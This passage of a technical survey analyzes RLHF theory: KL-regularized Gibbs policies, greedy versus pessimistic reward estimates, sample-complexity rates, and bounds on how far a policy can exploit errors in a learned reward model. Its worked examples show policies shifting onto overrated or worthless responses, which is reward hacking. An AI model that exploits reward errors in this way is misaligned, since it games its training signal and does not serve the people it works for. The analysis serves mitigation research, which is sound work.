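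| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | 1.36 |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Labelers compare a₁ with a₂ in n − 1 of the n comparisons and a₂ with a₃ in the remaining one. Although a₂ is worse than a₃ by 1, it wins that comparison with probability σ(−1), or 27%. When it does, maximum likelihood makes the first parameter as large as possible, given that θ must have length at most 2 and coordinates that sum to zero. The last column gives the resulting rewards when the other comparisons recover the difference between a₁ and a₂ exactly. The greedy policy then chooses a₁ and loses 1 relative to a₄.

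The proof derives the lower bound of 0.1 on the expected suboptimality gap (without the KL term) from the product of 0.26, 0.5 and 1. The factor of 0.5 conservatively allows for noise in the comparisons of a₁ with a₂. The proof justifies this factor only for n above 500, but the theorem covers every n above 1. As n grows, the expected gap approaches 0.27.

The greedy policy fails because it may choose any response, including those whose advantage over a₃ is estimated from only one label, not because the data cover the best response poorly. The data include no comparisons with a₄, but its features differ from those of a₃ exactly as those of a₁ differ from those of a₂. The data therefore determine its advantage over a₃ very precisely, and single-policy coverage in feature space is nearly perfect. A pessimistic algorithm succeeds on the same data, and its gap shrinks as 1/√n.

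The failure holds for every n because the dataset contains only one comparison between a₂ and a₃, so the share of such comparisons shrinks as n grows. If that share were fixed, the failure would disappear as n grew. For example, if labelers compared a₂ with a₃ 100 times, the probability that a₂ would win at least half of the comparisons is below 1 in 100,000. The theorem shows that the total number of comparisons guarantees nothing for a greedy policy if one important comparison remains rare.

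### The Gibbs policy on the same bandit

A Gibbs policy also needs a reference policy, which the construction does not specify. The table below gives the Gibbs policy's true reward in the unlucky case where a₂ beats a₃, for three possible reference policies. The first reference policy gives each response as often as it appears in the data when n = 1,000, so it almost always gives a₁ or a₂.

| Reference policy | True reward of reference | Gibbs policy, β = 1 | Gibbs policy, β = 0.1 |
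|---|---|---|---|
| Same frequencies as the data | −0.95 | −0.95 | −0.93 |
| Uniform over the four responses | −0.45 | −0.74 | −0.93 |
| a₁ and a₂ each 0.05%, the rest split equally | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.93 |

When the reference policy uses the data's frequencies, the KL penalty keeps the learned policy concentrated on the two worst responses. At β = 1, this happens even in the lucky case where a₃ wins. The problem barely shows in the suboptimality gap with the KL term. In the unlucky case at β = 1, that gap is below 0.001, while the gap without the KL term is 1.05. The first is small because the Gibbs policy for the true reward is concentrated on the same two responses.

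The last reference policy rarely gives the overrated responses. The KL penalty keeps them rare at β = 1 but not at β = 0.1, where the learned rewards multiply the odds of a₁ against a₃ by e^14.6, or about 2 million. At β = 0.1, a₁ and a₂ remain a minority of the KL-regularized policy's responses only if their combined reference probability is below about 1.2 in a million.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that their analysis gives a reason for InstructGPT's regularization, since it keeps the policy within the coverage of the data. Their own counterexample shows that this reason does not always hold, because a KL penalty helps only if the responses whose rewards the data leave uncertain are also improbable under the reference policy. Response C meets this condition in the three-response example. In the four-action bandit, however, the responses that labelers see most often are the ones whose rewards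 relative to the rest are uncertain. A confidence bound in feature space accounts for this uncertainty, which a penalty based on response frequencies cannot detect.

### Limits on the excess at a given KL budget

The penalty allows a bound that holds for every policy with divergence at most K. Let e = r̂ − r* be the reward error, shifted so that its mean under the reference policy is zero for each prompt. A policy's excess, defined as its gain in learned reward minus its gain in true reward, is then E_π[e].

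The Donsker–Varadhan inequality states that for any function h,

E_π[h] ≤ KL(π‖π_ref) + log E_ref[exp(h)].

This follows from the formula for the penalized objective, J(π) = β log Z − β·KL(π‖π_r), with β = 1 and h as the reward. Now set h = λe for some λ > 0, and suppose that the error is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, which means that log E_ref[exp(λe)] ≤ λ²σ²/2 for every λ. Dividing by λ gives

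E_π[e] ≤ K/λ + λσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2K)/σ, so

excess(π) ≤ σ√(2K).

*Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) states this inequality for the reward itself, where it limits the total gain from optimization. Experimenters had already measured a similar square-root curve for learned rewards. Mroueh adds a term proportional to K for somewhat heavier, sub-gamma tails. Bounds of this kind fail for errors with even heavier tails.

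If the error always lies in an interval of width M, Hoeffding's lemma gives σ ≤ M/2, and the bound becomes

excess(π) ≤ M√(K/2).

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) derives the same bound from Pinsker's inequality, which limits how much probability a policy can move at a given KL divergence. Neither proof assumes anything about how the policy was trained, so the bound also applies to policies that PPO fails to optimize fully.

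The range bound, M√(K/2), is useful only for budgets K below 2 nats, because the excess can never be larger than M. Ziegler and colleagues used targets of 6 and 10 nats, where the bound is trivial. In the three-response example, M is 2.5, and at K = 0.45 nats the bound is 1.19, about twice the exploitability of 0.59.

A smaller σ can give a better bound. When a single response with reference probability p is overrated by M and the rest are correct, the smallest valid σ is

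M·√((1 − 2p) / (2 log((1 − p)/p))).

For C, this is 0.88 instead of 1.25, which lowers the bound to 0.83. But σ can be far larger than the error's standard deviation. When p = 10⁻⁶ and M = 1, for example, the standard deviation is 0.001 and σ is 0.19. Developers can't estimate this σ from a few thousand responses, because the sample will almost certainly not include the overrated response.

Both bounds are upper limits, so a larger divergence does not always mean a larger excess. Wahi gives an example with three equally likely outputs, only one of which the learned reward overrates. A policy that moves probability away from that output can be 0.28 nats from the reference policy and have negative excess, while one that moves probability toward it has positive excess at only 0.013 nats. The policy with the most excess at a given divergence is proportional to π_ref·exp(e/λ). The Gibbs policy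 is the same as this policy when all differences in learned reward between outputs come from error.

### A rare response with a high learned reward

The Gibbs formula also limits how much more often the policy can give any one response than the reference policy does. If the learned rewards lie in an interval of width R_max, then Z is at least exp(r_min/β), where r_min is the lowest reward, and therefore

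π_r̂(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) = exp(r̂(x, y)/β) / Z ≤ exp(R_max/β).

For R_max = 1, the limit is 2.7 at β = 1, about 22,000 at β = 0.1, and 2.7 × 10⁴³ at β = 0.01. Multiplying the limit by the reward model's average absolute error under the reference policy gives a bound on its average error under the Gibbs policy. The reward model's performance on reference responses is therefore a good guide to its performance on the Gibbs policy's responses at β = 1, but not at β = 0.01 without further assumptions.

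Consider a worthless response that the reference policy gives once in a million samples. Its learned reward is 1, every other response has a learned reward of 0, and the true reward is 0 throughout. Any gain in learned reward is then pure error, and the Gibbs policy is the most exploitative policy at its divergence. It gives the worthless response with probability

10⁻⁶·e^(1/β) / (1 − 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁶·e^(1/β)).

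| β | Probability of the worthless response | KL (nats) | σ√(2K) | M√(K/2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003% | 0.000001 | 0.0003 | 0.0007 |
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| 0.072 | about 50% | 6.2 | 0.67 | 1.76 |
| 0.05 | 99.8% | 13.8 | 1.00 | 2.62 |
| 0.01 | >99.99% | 13.8 | 1.00 | 2.63 |

The excess is almost equal to the probability in the second column. That probability rises from 10% to 90% as β falls from 0.086 to 0.062, so halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 turns a policy that rarely fails into one that nearly always does. The density-ratio limit is the tighter bound before this rise, and the sub-Gaussian bound, σ√(2K), is tighter after it. At β = 0.1, the density-ratio limit is 0.022, which is almost exact. At β = 0.05, it is 485, while the sub-Gaussian bound is almost exact.

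The switch occurs when e^(1/β) reaches one million, at β = 1/log(10⁶) ≈ 0.072. More generally, a set of responses with total reference probability p and a learned reward higher than all others by Δ takes over near

β = Δ / log(1/p).

Because the value of β at which the switch occurs depends on p only through its logarithm, a low p gives little protection. Lowering p from one in a million to one in a trillion only halves that value.

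### The exact gain of the Gibbs policy

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, replace the square-root bound on the gain in learned reward with an equality. The proof starts from the rearranged Gibbs formula, r = β log(π_r/π_ref) + β log Z. The average of the right-hand side over responses from π_r is β·KL(π_r‖π_ref) + β log Z, and its average over responses from π_ref is −β·KL(π_ref‖π_r) + β log Z. Subtracting the second from the first gives

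E_{π_r}[r] − E_ref[r] = β·(KL(π_r‖π_ref) + KL(π_ref‖π_r)).

The sum in parentheses is the Jeffreys divergence. In the three-response example at β = 0.5, the two divergences are 0.45 and 0.52 nats, and the gain in learned reward is half their sum, 0.48. If the reward has a normal distribution under the reference policy with standard deviation s, both divergences equal s²/(2β²). The gain is then exactly s√(2K), so the square-root bound is tight.

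This identity holds whether the reward is right or wrong, so it cannot tell a real improvement from exploitation. For that purpose Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a version for two rewards. When the policy is the Gibbs policy for r̂, its gain in any other reward r′ is

Cov_ref(r′, exp(r̂/β)/Z),

a covariance over responses from the reference policy. With r′ = r* this is the gain in true reward. With r′ = r̂ − r* it is the excess, which is therefore the covariance between the reward error and the density ratio of the Gibbs policy. An error adds to the excess to the extent that it falls on responses whose probability the optimization raises. In the three-response example, C's density ratio at β = 0.5 is 5.3, and the covariance is 0.02 × 2.5 × 5.3 − 0.05, or 0.21.

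An inequality of Mroueh, who writes 1/β for the KL coefficient, connects the excess to the suboptimality gap. Written as an equality and in the notation used here, it is

excess(π_r̂) = β log E_{π*}[exp(e/β)] + (J(π*) − J(π_r̂)),

where π* is the Gibbs policy for the true reward and the gap includes the KL term. In the example at β = 0.5 the first term is only 0.005, and the gap accounts for the remaining 0.21. The four-action bandit shows that the gap can also be tiny when the policy's responses are terrible, so neither number can replace the policy's true reward.

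Monteiro Paes and colleagues also compare the Gibbs policies for the true and the learned reward at the same β. The difference in true reward is a covariance that contains the factor exp((r̂ − r*)/β), so they conclude that the damage grows exponentially with the reward error and with 1/β. The growth is exponential only at first. In the one-in-a-million example, the probability of the worthless response grows like e^(1/β) until it reaches a few tenths, then levels off because it cannot exceed 1. The formula also divides the exponential factor by its average, so an error that is the same for every response does no damage.

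A large reward error can even increase the true reward of the policy. If r̂ = 2r*, the error is as large as the reward itself, but doubling the reward has the same effect as halving β, so the resulting policy has at least as high a true reward as the Gibbs policy for r* at the original β. Comparing two rewards at the same β therefore mixes differences in scale with differences in which responses score higher. Comparing them at the same KL divergence avoids this.

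They also bound the difference in true reward between the Gibbs policies for any two bounded rewards. The bound is the product of the standard deviation of r* under the reference policy, the root-mean-square difference between the two rewards under the same policy, and a constant of at most exp(2b/β)/β, where b is the largest absolute value of either reward. The exponential factor is the density-ratio limit again, since rewards between −b and b have a range of 2b. At b = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the upper limit on the constant is about 220,000.

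The covariance formula requires only samples from the reference policy, so developers can estimate the gain before training. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated it for summarization with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and for safety with Zephyr-7B. The estimates typically stabilized with fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt, though more slowly at small β. Best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest learned reward, came close to the estimated optimum at every divergence. PPO, DPO and GRPO (a relative of PPO that scores responses in groups) stayed substantially below it. The trained policies are therefore not even approximately Gibbs policies, so the exact formulas do not apply to them.

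The estimates can miss exploitation when the exploited response is rare. With m samples per prompt, the estimated divergence of the Gibbs policy cannot exceed log m, which is 9.2 nats for the 10,000 samples they used to compute the optimum. In the one-in-a-million example, 10,000 samples have about a 1% chance of including the worthless response. If it is missing, the estimated gain is zero at every β, including 0.05, where the actual gain is 0.998. They suggest using this method to choose among reward models without training any policy. The method would detect errors on common responses but could select a reward model with a serious error on a rare one.

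### When the two analyses coincide

Suppose that the responses with the highest learned reward have total reference probability p, and that their reward exceeds all others by at least Δ. The Gibbs policy gives any other response with a probability of at most ((1 − p)/p)·e^(−Δ/β). It therefore agrees with a full best response at least a fraction 1 − δ of the time if

β ≤ Δ / log((1 − p)/(pδ)).

In the one-in-a-million example with δ = 0.01, this requires β ≤ 0.054. At such values the penalty changes the result only slightly, so the greedy analysis is accurate. With a KL budget instead of a penalty, the corresponding threshold is log(1/p), the smallest budget that allows a policy to give only those responses.

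The values of β preferred for InstructGPT, about 0.01 to 0.02, are low by this standard. At β = 0.02 and Δ = 1, the highest-scoring responses receive most of the policy's probability if their total reference probability is more than about e^(−50), or 2 × 10⁻²². This set might include every response with some feature that the reward model overrates. With a smaller margin, the set needs a higher reference probability, about 0.7% at Δ = 0.1.

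The two analyses can also lead to the same conclusion at large β if the reference policy often produces the overrated responses. Wahi compares two learned rewards on five outputs, where the reference policy's average true reward is 0.31. One learned reward overrates two rare outputs. As β falls to 0.05, the Gibbs policy's true reward first rises to about 0.67 and then drops to 0.40. The other learned reward gives 0.90 to a worthless output that the reference policy produces half the time. With this reward, the Gibbs policy's true reward falls from the start as β decreases. At β = 0.5, its KL divergence from the reference policy is only 0.06 nats, but its true reward is down to 0.26. A full best response would have a true reward of 0, so the KL penalty reduces the damage, but no value of β makes the Gibbs policy better than the reference policy.

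The penalty is most valuable between these cases, when the overrated responses are rare, β is above their switching point, and the learned reward is right about common responses. The greedy analysis is much too pessimistic here. Actual training may extend this range of cases, because an algorithm such as PPO must sample a response before it can reinforce it. In a run of 2 million episodes on a single prompt, a policy that stayed near the reference policy would produce a one-in-a-million response about twice. The Gibbs policy may exploit reward errors on much rarer responses, which a training run may never sample unless it first makes similar responses more common.

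## How the KL penalty changes the number of comparisons needed

The KL penalty limits how far a policy can follow a wrong reward, and it also changes how quickly the policy approaches the optimum as comparisons accumulate. Without a penalty, an algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε² samples to bring the suboptimality gap below ε. The first analyses with a penalty, including those by Xiong and colleagues and by Song and colleagues, found the same rate. In 2024, Zhao and colleagues proved a rate of 1/ε for the gap in the KL-regularized objective when ε is small, so halving ε only doubles the number of comparisons.

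### Where the older proofs lose the penalty

Let e = r̂ − r* be the reward error, and let π* and π̂ be the Gibbs policies for the true and the learned reward at the same β. Write Ĵ for the penalized objective with r̂ in place of r*. Then

J(π*) − J(π̂) = (E_π̂[e] − E_π*[e]) + (Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)).

Since π̂ maximizes Ĵ, the last bracket is at most zero, and the older proofs drop it. They then bound the two averages of e separately, as in the proof of Song and colleagues, which introduces a coverage coefficient C. The mean squared error falls as 1/n, so n must be of order C²/ε².

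β enters this argument only through the coverage coefficient. Most of the looseness in the bound comes from bounding the two averages separately. If r̂ is close to r*, then π̂ is close to π*, and the averages nearly cancel. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) instead traces the slow rate to the cancellation of the KL terms. But the dropped bracket equals −β·KL(π*‖π̂), and keeping it would only halve the bound when the errors are small.

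### The gap as a KL divergence

The rearranged form of the objective already gives the gap exactly. For the true reward and every policy π,

J(π*) − J(π) = β·KL(π‖π*).

To see how this depends on the reward error, let π_t be the Gibbs policy for r* + t·e, which moves from π* to π̂ as t goes from 0 to 1. Its probabilities are proportional to π*·exp(te/β), and therefore

KL(π_t‖π*) = t·E_{π_t}[e]/β − log E_π*[exp(te/β)].

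The derivative of the right-hand side with respect to t is t·Var_{π_t}(e)/β², because the terms with E_{π_t}[e] cancel. Integrating and multiplying by β gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) = (1/β) ∫₀¹ t·Var_{π_t}(e) dt.

If the variance hardly changes along the path, the gap is about Var(e)/(2β), so halving the error cuts the gap to about a quarter. This happens because J is flat at its maximum, so a small displacement from π* reduces J only by a second-order amount. Zhao and colleagues use the mean value theorem to get a similar bound of E[e²]/β, where the expectation is taken under some policy on the path.

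Suppose the error is never larger than 0.1 in either direction. Its variance is then at most 0.01, while the older argument gives a bound of 0.2 for every β. The gap is largest when the learned reward is 0.1 too high for some responses and 0.1 too low for all others, in the least favorable proportions.

| β | Second-order bound | Ordinary bound | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.2 | 0.005 |
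| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.047 |
| 0.025 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.16 |

The second-order bound is nearly exact at β = 0.1 and useless at β = 0.01, where the ordinary one is smaller.

When the error is larger than β, the variance can also change greatly along the path. In the three-response example at β = 0.5, the reward model overrates C by 2.5, or five times β. The actual gap is 0.21, but the formula Var(e)/(2β) gives 0.005 with the variance under π*, which almost never produces C, and 0.59 with the variance under π̂.

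To convert this into a number of comparisons, suppose the error after n comparisons is at most √(V/n), where V combines the size of the reward class, the coverage coefficient and the exponential factor from the sigmoid. The gap is then at most the smaller of 2√(V/n) and V/(2βn). The second bound is smaller once the gap is below 8β. In published theorems, which omit such constants, the change occurs at ε of order β.

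### Collecting labels in two batches

Zhao and colleagues measure the size of the reward class by its covering number N, the number of reward functions needed to approximate every member of the class to within ε. For a linear reward, log N is the number of features times a logarithmic factor. They prove that for any algorithm, any ε below 1/256 and any β below 1/4, there is a problem on which the algorithm needs at least on the order of

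min(log N / (βε), log N / ε²)

samples. The bound is the same whether people rate single responses or compare pairs. The first term is the smaller one when ε < β, so a developer who is content with a gap larger than β gains nothing from the penalty in the worst case.

Their algorithm nearly matches this bound with only two rounds of labeling:

- Labelers judge m samples from the reference policy. The algorithm fits a first reward model and computes its Gibbs policy.
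- Labelers judge n samples from that intermediate policy. The algorithm refits the reward model to both batches and returns the new Gibbs policy.

For comparisons, the batch sizes are of order

m = D²·e^B·log N / β² and n = e^B·log N / (βε),

where B is the largest possible reward and D² is the feature-space coverage coefficient of the reference policy.

The first batch only has to give a roughly accurate reward estimate for every response. The squared error at any response is at most D² times the average squared error on the data, so m comparisons of this order reduce the largest error to β. An error of β changes the exponent r/β by at most 1. The intermediate policy's probabilities then differ from those of every policy on the path from π* to π̂ by a factor of at most e⁴, or about 55. The second batch therefore covers the path well no matter how poorly the reference policy covers it, and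 its size does not depend on D².

This bound adds a coverage term, D²/β², to an accuracy term, 1/(βε), whereas earlier bounds multiplied 1/(βε) by D². The saving in comparisons depends on how far ε is below β. For a linear reward with 4,096 features, the lowest possible value of D² is about 4,096. With that value, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the sum is about 411,000 and the product is 4.1 million, leaving out the factors e^B and log N. If β is 0.02 instead, the figures are 10.2 million and 20.5 million, so the saving shrinks from a factor of ten to a factor of two.

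Under the local coverage condition of Song and colleagues, which limits density ratios within a KL ball, the algorithm needs C_K·log N/(βε) samples, again multiplied by e^B when the data are comparisons. This improves on the C_K²/ε² of the older analysis unless β is far below ε, but the coverage coefficient C_K still multiplies the other terms. The paper leaves open whether an additive dependence on coverage is possible under this condition.

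### Offline data and single-policy coverage

A developer who cannot collect the second batch has to rely on comparisons from the reference policy. For this case, the analysis of Zhao and colleagues gives a sample size of order D²·log N/(βε), where D² has to cover every response. This is because the variance in the gap formula is averaged over intermediate policies on the path from π* to π̂, which may favor responses that π* never gives.

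Zhao, Ji and colleagues remove this requirement by using a pessimistic reward estimate, which with high probability never exceeds the true reward. The derivative of E_{π_t}[e²] along the path is Cov_{π_t}(e², e)/β. When the error e is never positive, more negative errors have larger squares, so this covariance is never positive. The mean squared error is therefore largest at the start of the path, under π*. The gap is then at most E_π*[e²]/(2β), so the data need to cover only π*.

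In the three-response example, the effect of an error depends heavily on its sign. At β = 0.5, overrating C by 2.5 causes a gap of 0.21, while underrating it by the same amount causes a gap of 0.0004, because the optimal policy hardly ever gives C anyway.

The resulting sample complexity is of order D²_π*·log N/(βε), where D²_π* averages the feature-space coefficient over responses from π*. The paper also gives a lower bound of order

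C*·log N · min(1/(βε), 1/ε²),

where C* limits the density ratio π*/π_ref. Its proof uses a set of prompts with two responses each. The reference policy gives one of the two with probability 1/C*, and the expected reward of this rare response is either 0.5 + δ or 0.5 − δ. The other response has a known reward, chosen so that the Gibbs policy would split its probability evenly if δ were zero. An even split is where reward errors move the policy most. When δ is small enough that the labels do not reveal its sign, any policy must do badly in at least one of the two cases, because its gaps in the two cases add up to at least

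2β log cosh(δ/(2β)).

This expression is about δ²/(4β) when δ is well below β, and about δ when δ is well above β. If δ is of order 1/√n, the first case gives the fast rate, of order 1/(βn), and the second gives the slow rate, of order 1/√n.

The factor C* can be very large. A policy with divergence K from the reference policy has a density ratio of at least e^K at some response, because the divergence is an average of the logarithm of that ratio. If π* has a divergence of 10 nats, C* is at least 22,000. But the lower bound applies to the hardest problem with a given C*, and a problem with a structured reward can need far fewer comparisons. In the paper's linear bandit example, the best response can be arbitrarily rare, but its features are the sum of two common responses' features. As the best response gets rarer, C* grows without limit, while D²_π* stays below 12 because labels on the common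 responses determine the best response's reward.

The main theorems cover noisy numerical ratings, and an appendix extends them to comparisons. In simulations with two-armed bandits, the gap fell roughly in proportion to 1/n, and worse coverage increased it at every sample size n.

According to *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, a policy that maximizes the penalized learned reward without pessimism also reaches the fast rate of 1/n, but with an additional factor of exp(1/β) for rewards between 0 and 1. This factor is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and 5 × 10²¹ at β = 0.02. Ordinary RLHF uses the plain reward estimate, so this is the guarantee that applies to it when coverage is limited to one policy.

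### Both regimes in offline bandits

The same paper, from May 2026, determines the offline rate at every strength of the penalty when each response has its own unrelated reward. With S prompts and A responses per prompt, the best achievable gap is of order

min(SAC*/(βn), √(SAC*/n)),

up to logarithms. The two expressions are equal when β = √(SAC*/n), and both are then equal to β. The fast rate thus sets in only after the gap has come down to about β.

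The hardest problems differ between the two regimes. Under a strong penalty, the optimal policy gives every response some probability, so an algorithm must estimate every reward, and the errors add up. Under a weak penalty, the hardest problems have several equally good responses. Even as β goes to zero, the Gibbs policy spreads its probability over them in proportion to π_ref, so C* stays small. In the basic construction, a third of the responses are optimal and the reference policy is uniform, so C* is 3. Earlier lower bounds used problems with a single best response and were too small by a factor of √A.

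The result is irrelevant to whole responses from a language model, because the number of possible responses makes the factor A enormous. Only the versions with log N apply there, and their upper and lower bounds do not yet match.

### Penalizing the forward divergence

Some fine-tuning methods penalize KL(π_ref‖π), the forward divergence, instead of KL(π‖π_ref). The optimal policy then has the form

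π*(y) = β·π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y)),

where λ is a constant above the highest reward that makes the probabilities sum to one. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* proves the first 1/ε rates for this objective, again with a pessimistic reward estimate. For unrelated rewards the sample complexity is of order C*²·SA/(βε), against a lower bound of SA/(βε), and the rate returns to 1/ε² when β is small. The earlier proof does not carry over, because the error no longer has to decrease along the path from π* to π̂. The paper replaces that step with an argument from convex duality.

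A fast rate for this objective is little evidence that it protects against reward errors. In the three-response example at β = 0.5, the Gibbs policy gives the overrated response C about 10% of the time. The optimal policy under the forward penalty gives C 44% of the time, and the policy's true reward is −0.08, below the reference policy's 0.36. Lowering C's reference probability would not help much, since C's share stays above 40% however small that probability is. The forward divergence mainly penalizes a policy for dropping responses that the reference policy gives, and penalizes it very little for making a rare response more common.

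### Tasks with several steps

In a longer task, each action affects which situations come next. The gap identity still holds, with the KL divergence now taken between the distributions of whole trajectories. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, uses it to find the rate for a task with effective horizon H, meaning that rewards more than about H steps ahead count for little. With N samples of every action in every state, the gap is of order

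min(√(H³/N), H³/(βN)),

up to logarithms, and no algorithm can do better over most of the range. The change from slow to fast comes at N = H³/β², which is 100,000 samples per action for H = 10 and β = 0.1. Earlier 1/ε guarantees, for other algorithms, had H⁵ in place of H³. Liu shows that treating the errors at successive steps as unrelated worst cases gives H⁴, and reaches H³ by using the equation that links these errors along the trajectory.

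Liu also derives the exact limit of N times the expected gap. This limit is a weighted variance of the estimated values divided by 2β, the multi-step counterpart of Var(e)/(2β). On seven simulated tasks, it agreed with the measured gap to within 2.1%. On randomly generated tasks, the limit was several orders of magnitude below H³/β, so the worst-case rate can greatly overstate the gap.

The theorem assumes that the rewards are known and only the transitions between states have to be learned. If each token counts as a step, a language model has no transitions to learn, because the next state is the text so far plus the new token. The result is more relevant to conversations and tool use, where the reply to a message is uncertain, but it still doesn't account for errors in the reward model.

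With a fixed dataset, known guarantees are much weaker. Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*, analyze an algorithm that updates its value estimates one transition at a time. With pessimism, its sample complexity is of order H⁷SAC*/(βε), where S is now the number of states. Without pessimism, their bound contains a factor of exp(H(H + 1)/β), which is about 10²⁶ for a two-step task at β = 0.1. They give no lower bound, so a better analysis may improve either bound.

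### From the regularized gap to plain reward

A gap of ε with the KL term also limits the shortfall in plain reward. Let π be any comparison policy. Since J(π) ≤ J(π*) ≤ J(π̂) + ε, moving the KL terms to the right-hand side gives

E_π[r*] − E_π̂[r*] ≤ ε + β·(KL(π‖π_ref) − KL(π̂‖π_ref)) ≤ ε + β·KL(π‖π_ref).

More comparisons reduce only ε. The whole bound goes to zero only if β falls in proportion to ε, and then 1/(βε) is again of order 1/ε². Suppose the comparison policy is 10 nats from the reference policy and the shortfall should be at most 0.1, split equally between the two terms. Then ε is 0.05 and β is 0.005, which puts the problem in the slow regime because β is below ε. Liu makes the same observation for multi-step tasks.

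The bound can be loose when the best response is clearly better than the others. In the three-response example with a perfect reward model, the policy at β = 0.2 has an expected reward only 0.01 below that of always giving B, while β·KL(π‖π_ref) is 0.19. With a clear margin, β can therefore stay much larger than ε. But a developer would have to know the margin to rely on this, and many responses to a typical prompt are almost equally good.

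At the values of β that developers use, the fast rate also applies only once there are many comparisons. For β = 0.02 and a linear reward with 4,096 features, this threshold, log N/β², is at least about 10 million comparisons, before any factor for coverage or the sigmoid. Meta's developers began LLaMA 2 with 1.5 million open-source comparisons. The theorems leave out constants, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that current practice is in the slow regime.

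At large β the gap is small partly because there is less to learn. In the three-response example at β = 5, the reference policy has a gap of 0.027 with the KL term included, before any comparisons are collected. Zhao, Ji and colleagues prove an extreme version of this for penalties stronger than KL, such as the chi-squared divergence, where the sample complexity is of order log N/(βε) with no coverage coefficient. They explain that the penalty keeps both the optimal and the learned policy close to π_ref, where the data are. The guarantee is therefore relative to an optimum that is itself near π_ref.

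Even at a fixed β, the fast rate does not extend to the true reward or to the excess, which is the gain in learned reward minus the gain in true reward. Small errors e in the learned reward have no first-order effect on the penalized objective because π* maximizes it. But π* does not maximize the true reward, so a small error changes the true reward by about Cov_π*(r*, e)/β. The excess equals E_π̂[e] − E_ref[e], and these two averages do not cancel as the error shrinks because π̂ approaches π* rather than π_ref.

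The table shows both effects in the three-response example at β = 0.5, when the learned reward is wrong only about B.

| Error in B's learned reward | Gap with the KL term | True reward relative to π* | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.0016 | −0.031 | −0.041 |
| −0.01 | 0.000015 | −0.0029 | −0.0044 |
| +0.01 | 0.000014 | +0.0029 | +0.0045 |
| +0.1 | 0.0013 | +0.027 | +0.047 |

When the reward error falls tenfold, the regularized gap falls about a hundredfold, but the other two columns fall only about tenfold. Since the reward error shrinks like 1/√n with n comparisons, bringing the excess below ε generally still takes on the order of 1/ε² comparisons, even where on the order of 1/ε are enough for the regularized gap.

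## Pessimistic reward estimates

The fast offline rate in the previous section required a pessimistic reward estimate, one that with high probability never exceeds the true reward. Such an estimate also limits exploitability, even when nothing limits the policy's divergence from π_ref.

### The error that optimization selects

The previous section's decomposition of the gap with the KL term holds for any comparison policy π, as Xiong and colleagues show. With π̂ again the Gibbs policy of the learned reward,

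J(π) − J(π̂) = E_π[r* − r̂] + E_π̂[r̂ − r*] − β·KL(π‖π̂).

The term E_π[r* − r̂] is the amount by which the learned reward underestimates the comparison policy's expected reward. Standard concentration arguments apply because the comparison policy does not depend on the preference data. The term E_π̂[r̂ − r*] is the amount by which the learned reward overestimates the learned policy's expected reward. It is hard to control because r̂ and π̂ come from the same data, and a policy that favors responses with high estimated rewards also favors responses whose rewards are overestimated. For example, suppose 100 responses are equally good and their estimated rewards have independent, mean-zero normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The expected error is zero for any response fixed in advance, but about 0.25 for the response with the highest estimate.

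In the three-response example at β = 0.5, the gap is 0.21, the sum of 0.26 from overrating the learned policy, −0.002 from the error under the comparison policy, and −0.05 from the divergence.

Now let w(x, y) be wide enough that, with high probability, |r̂ − r*| ≤ w at every response, and optimize r_low = r̂ − w instead of r̂. Whatever policy π_low the optimizer returns, r_low cannot overrate it. Since r* − r_low is at most 2w,

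J(π) − J(π_low) ≤ 2E_π[w] − β·KL(π‖π_low).

The data therefore need to cover only the comparison policy. The excess also has a simple limit. With r_low as the learned reward, every policy satisfies

excess(π) = E_π[r_low − r*] + E_ref[r* − r_low] ≤ 2E_ref[w].

This holds at any KL budget and for the full best response.

In the example, with rewards measured relative to A, the coverage factors for B and C are 1.47 and 5.08. If the root-mean-square error on the compared pairs is at most 0.5, the lower bounds for A, B and C are 0, 0.27 and −1.04.

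| Policy | True reward, optimizing r̂ | True reward, optimizing r_low |
|---|---|---|
| Gibbs policy, β = 5 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gibbs policy, β = 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Gibbs policy, β = 0.05 | −1.00 | 0.99 |
| Full best response | −1.00 | 1.00 |

Unrestricted exploitability falls from 2.45 to 0.28. At moderate β, pessimism is a disadvantage because it underrates B by more than the penalty requires. But it lets developers lower β without the policy switching to C.

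### Pessimistic maximum likelihood

Zhu and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm for linear rewards:

1. Fit θ̂ to the comparisons by maximum likelihood and compute the data covariance Σ_D.
2. Form the set of all allowed θ with ‖θ − θ̂‖ ≤ f in the norm of Σ_D + λI, where f = C·√((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²) is the earlier bound on the error of θ̂. The set therefore contains the true θ* with probability at least 1 − δ.
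3. Score each policy by its lowest expected reward over the set, relative to a baseline feature vector v. If m is the policy's average feature vector, the score is ⟨θ̂, m − v⟩ − f·‖m − v‖, with the last norm taken in the inverse of Σ_D + λI.
4. Return the policy with the highest score.

There is no KL penalty, and the guarantee is that the gap without the KL term is at most a constant times f·‖m* − v‖, where m* is the optimal policy's average feature vector. The same bound holds when any other comparison policy replaces the optimal one. If λ is about (d + log(1/δ))/(B²γ²n), the regularization increases the bound by only a constant factor.

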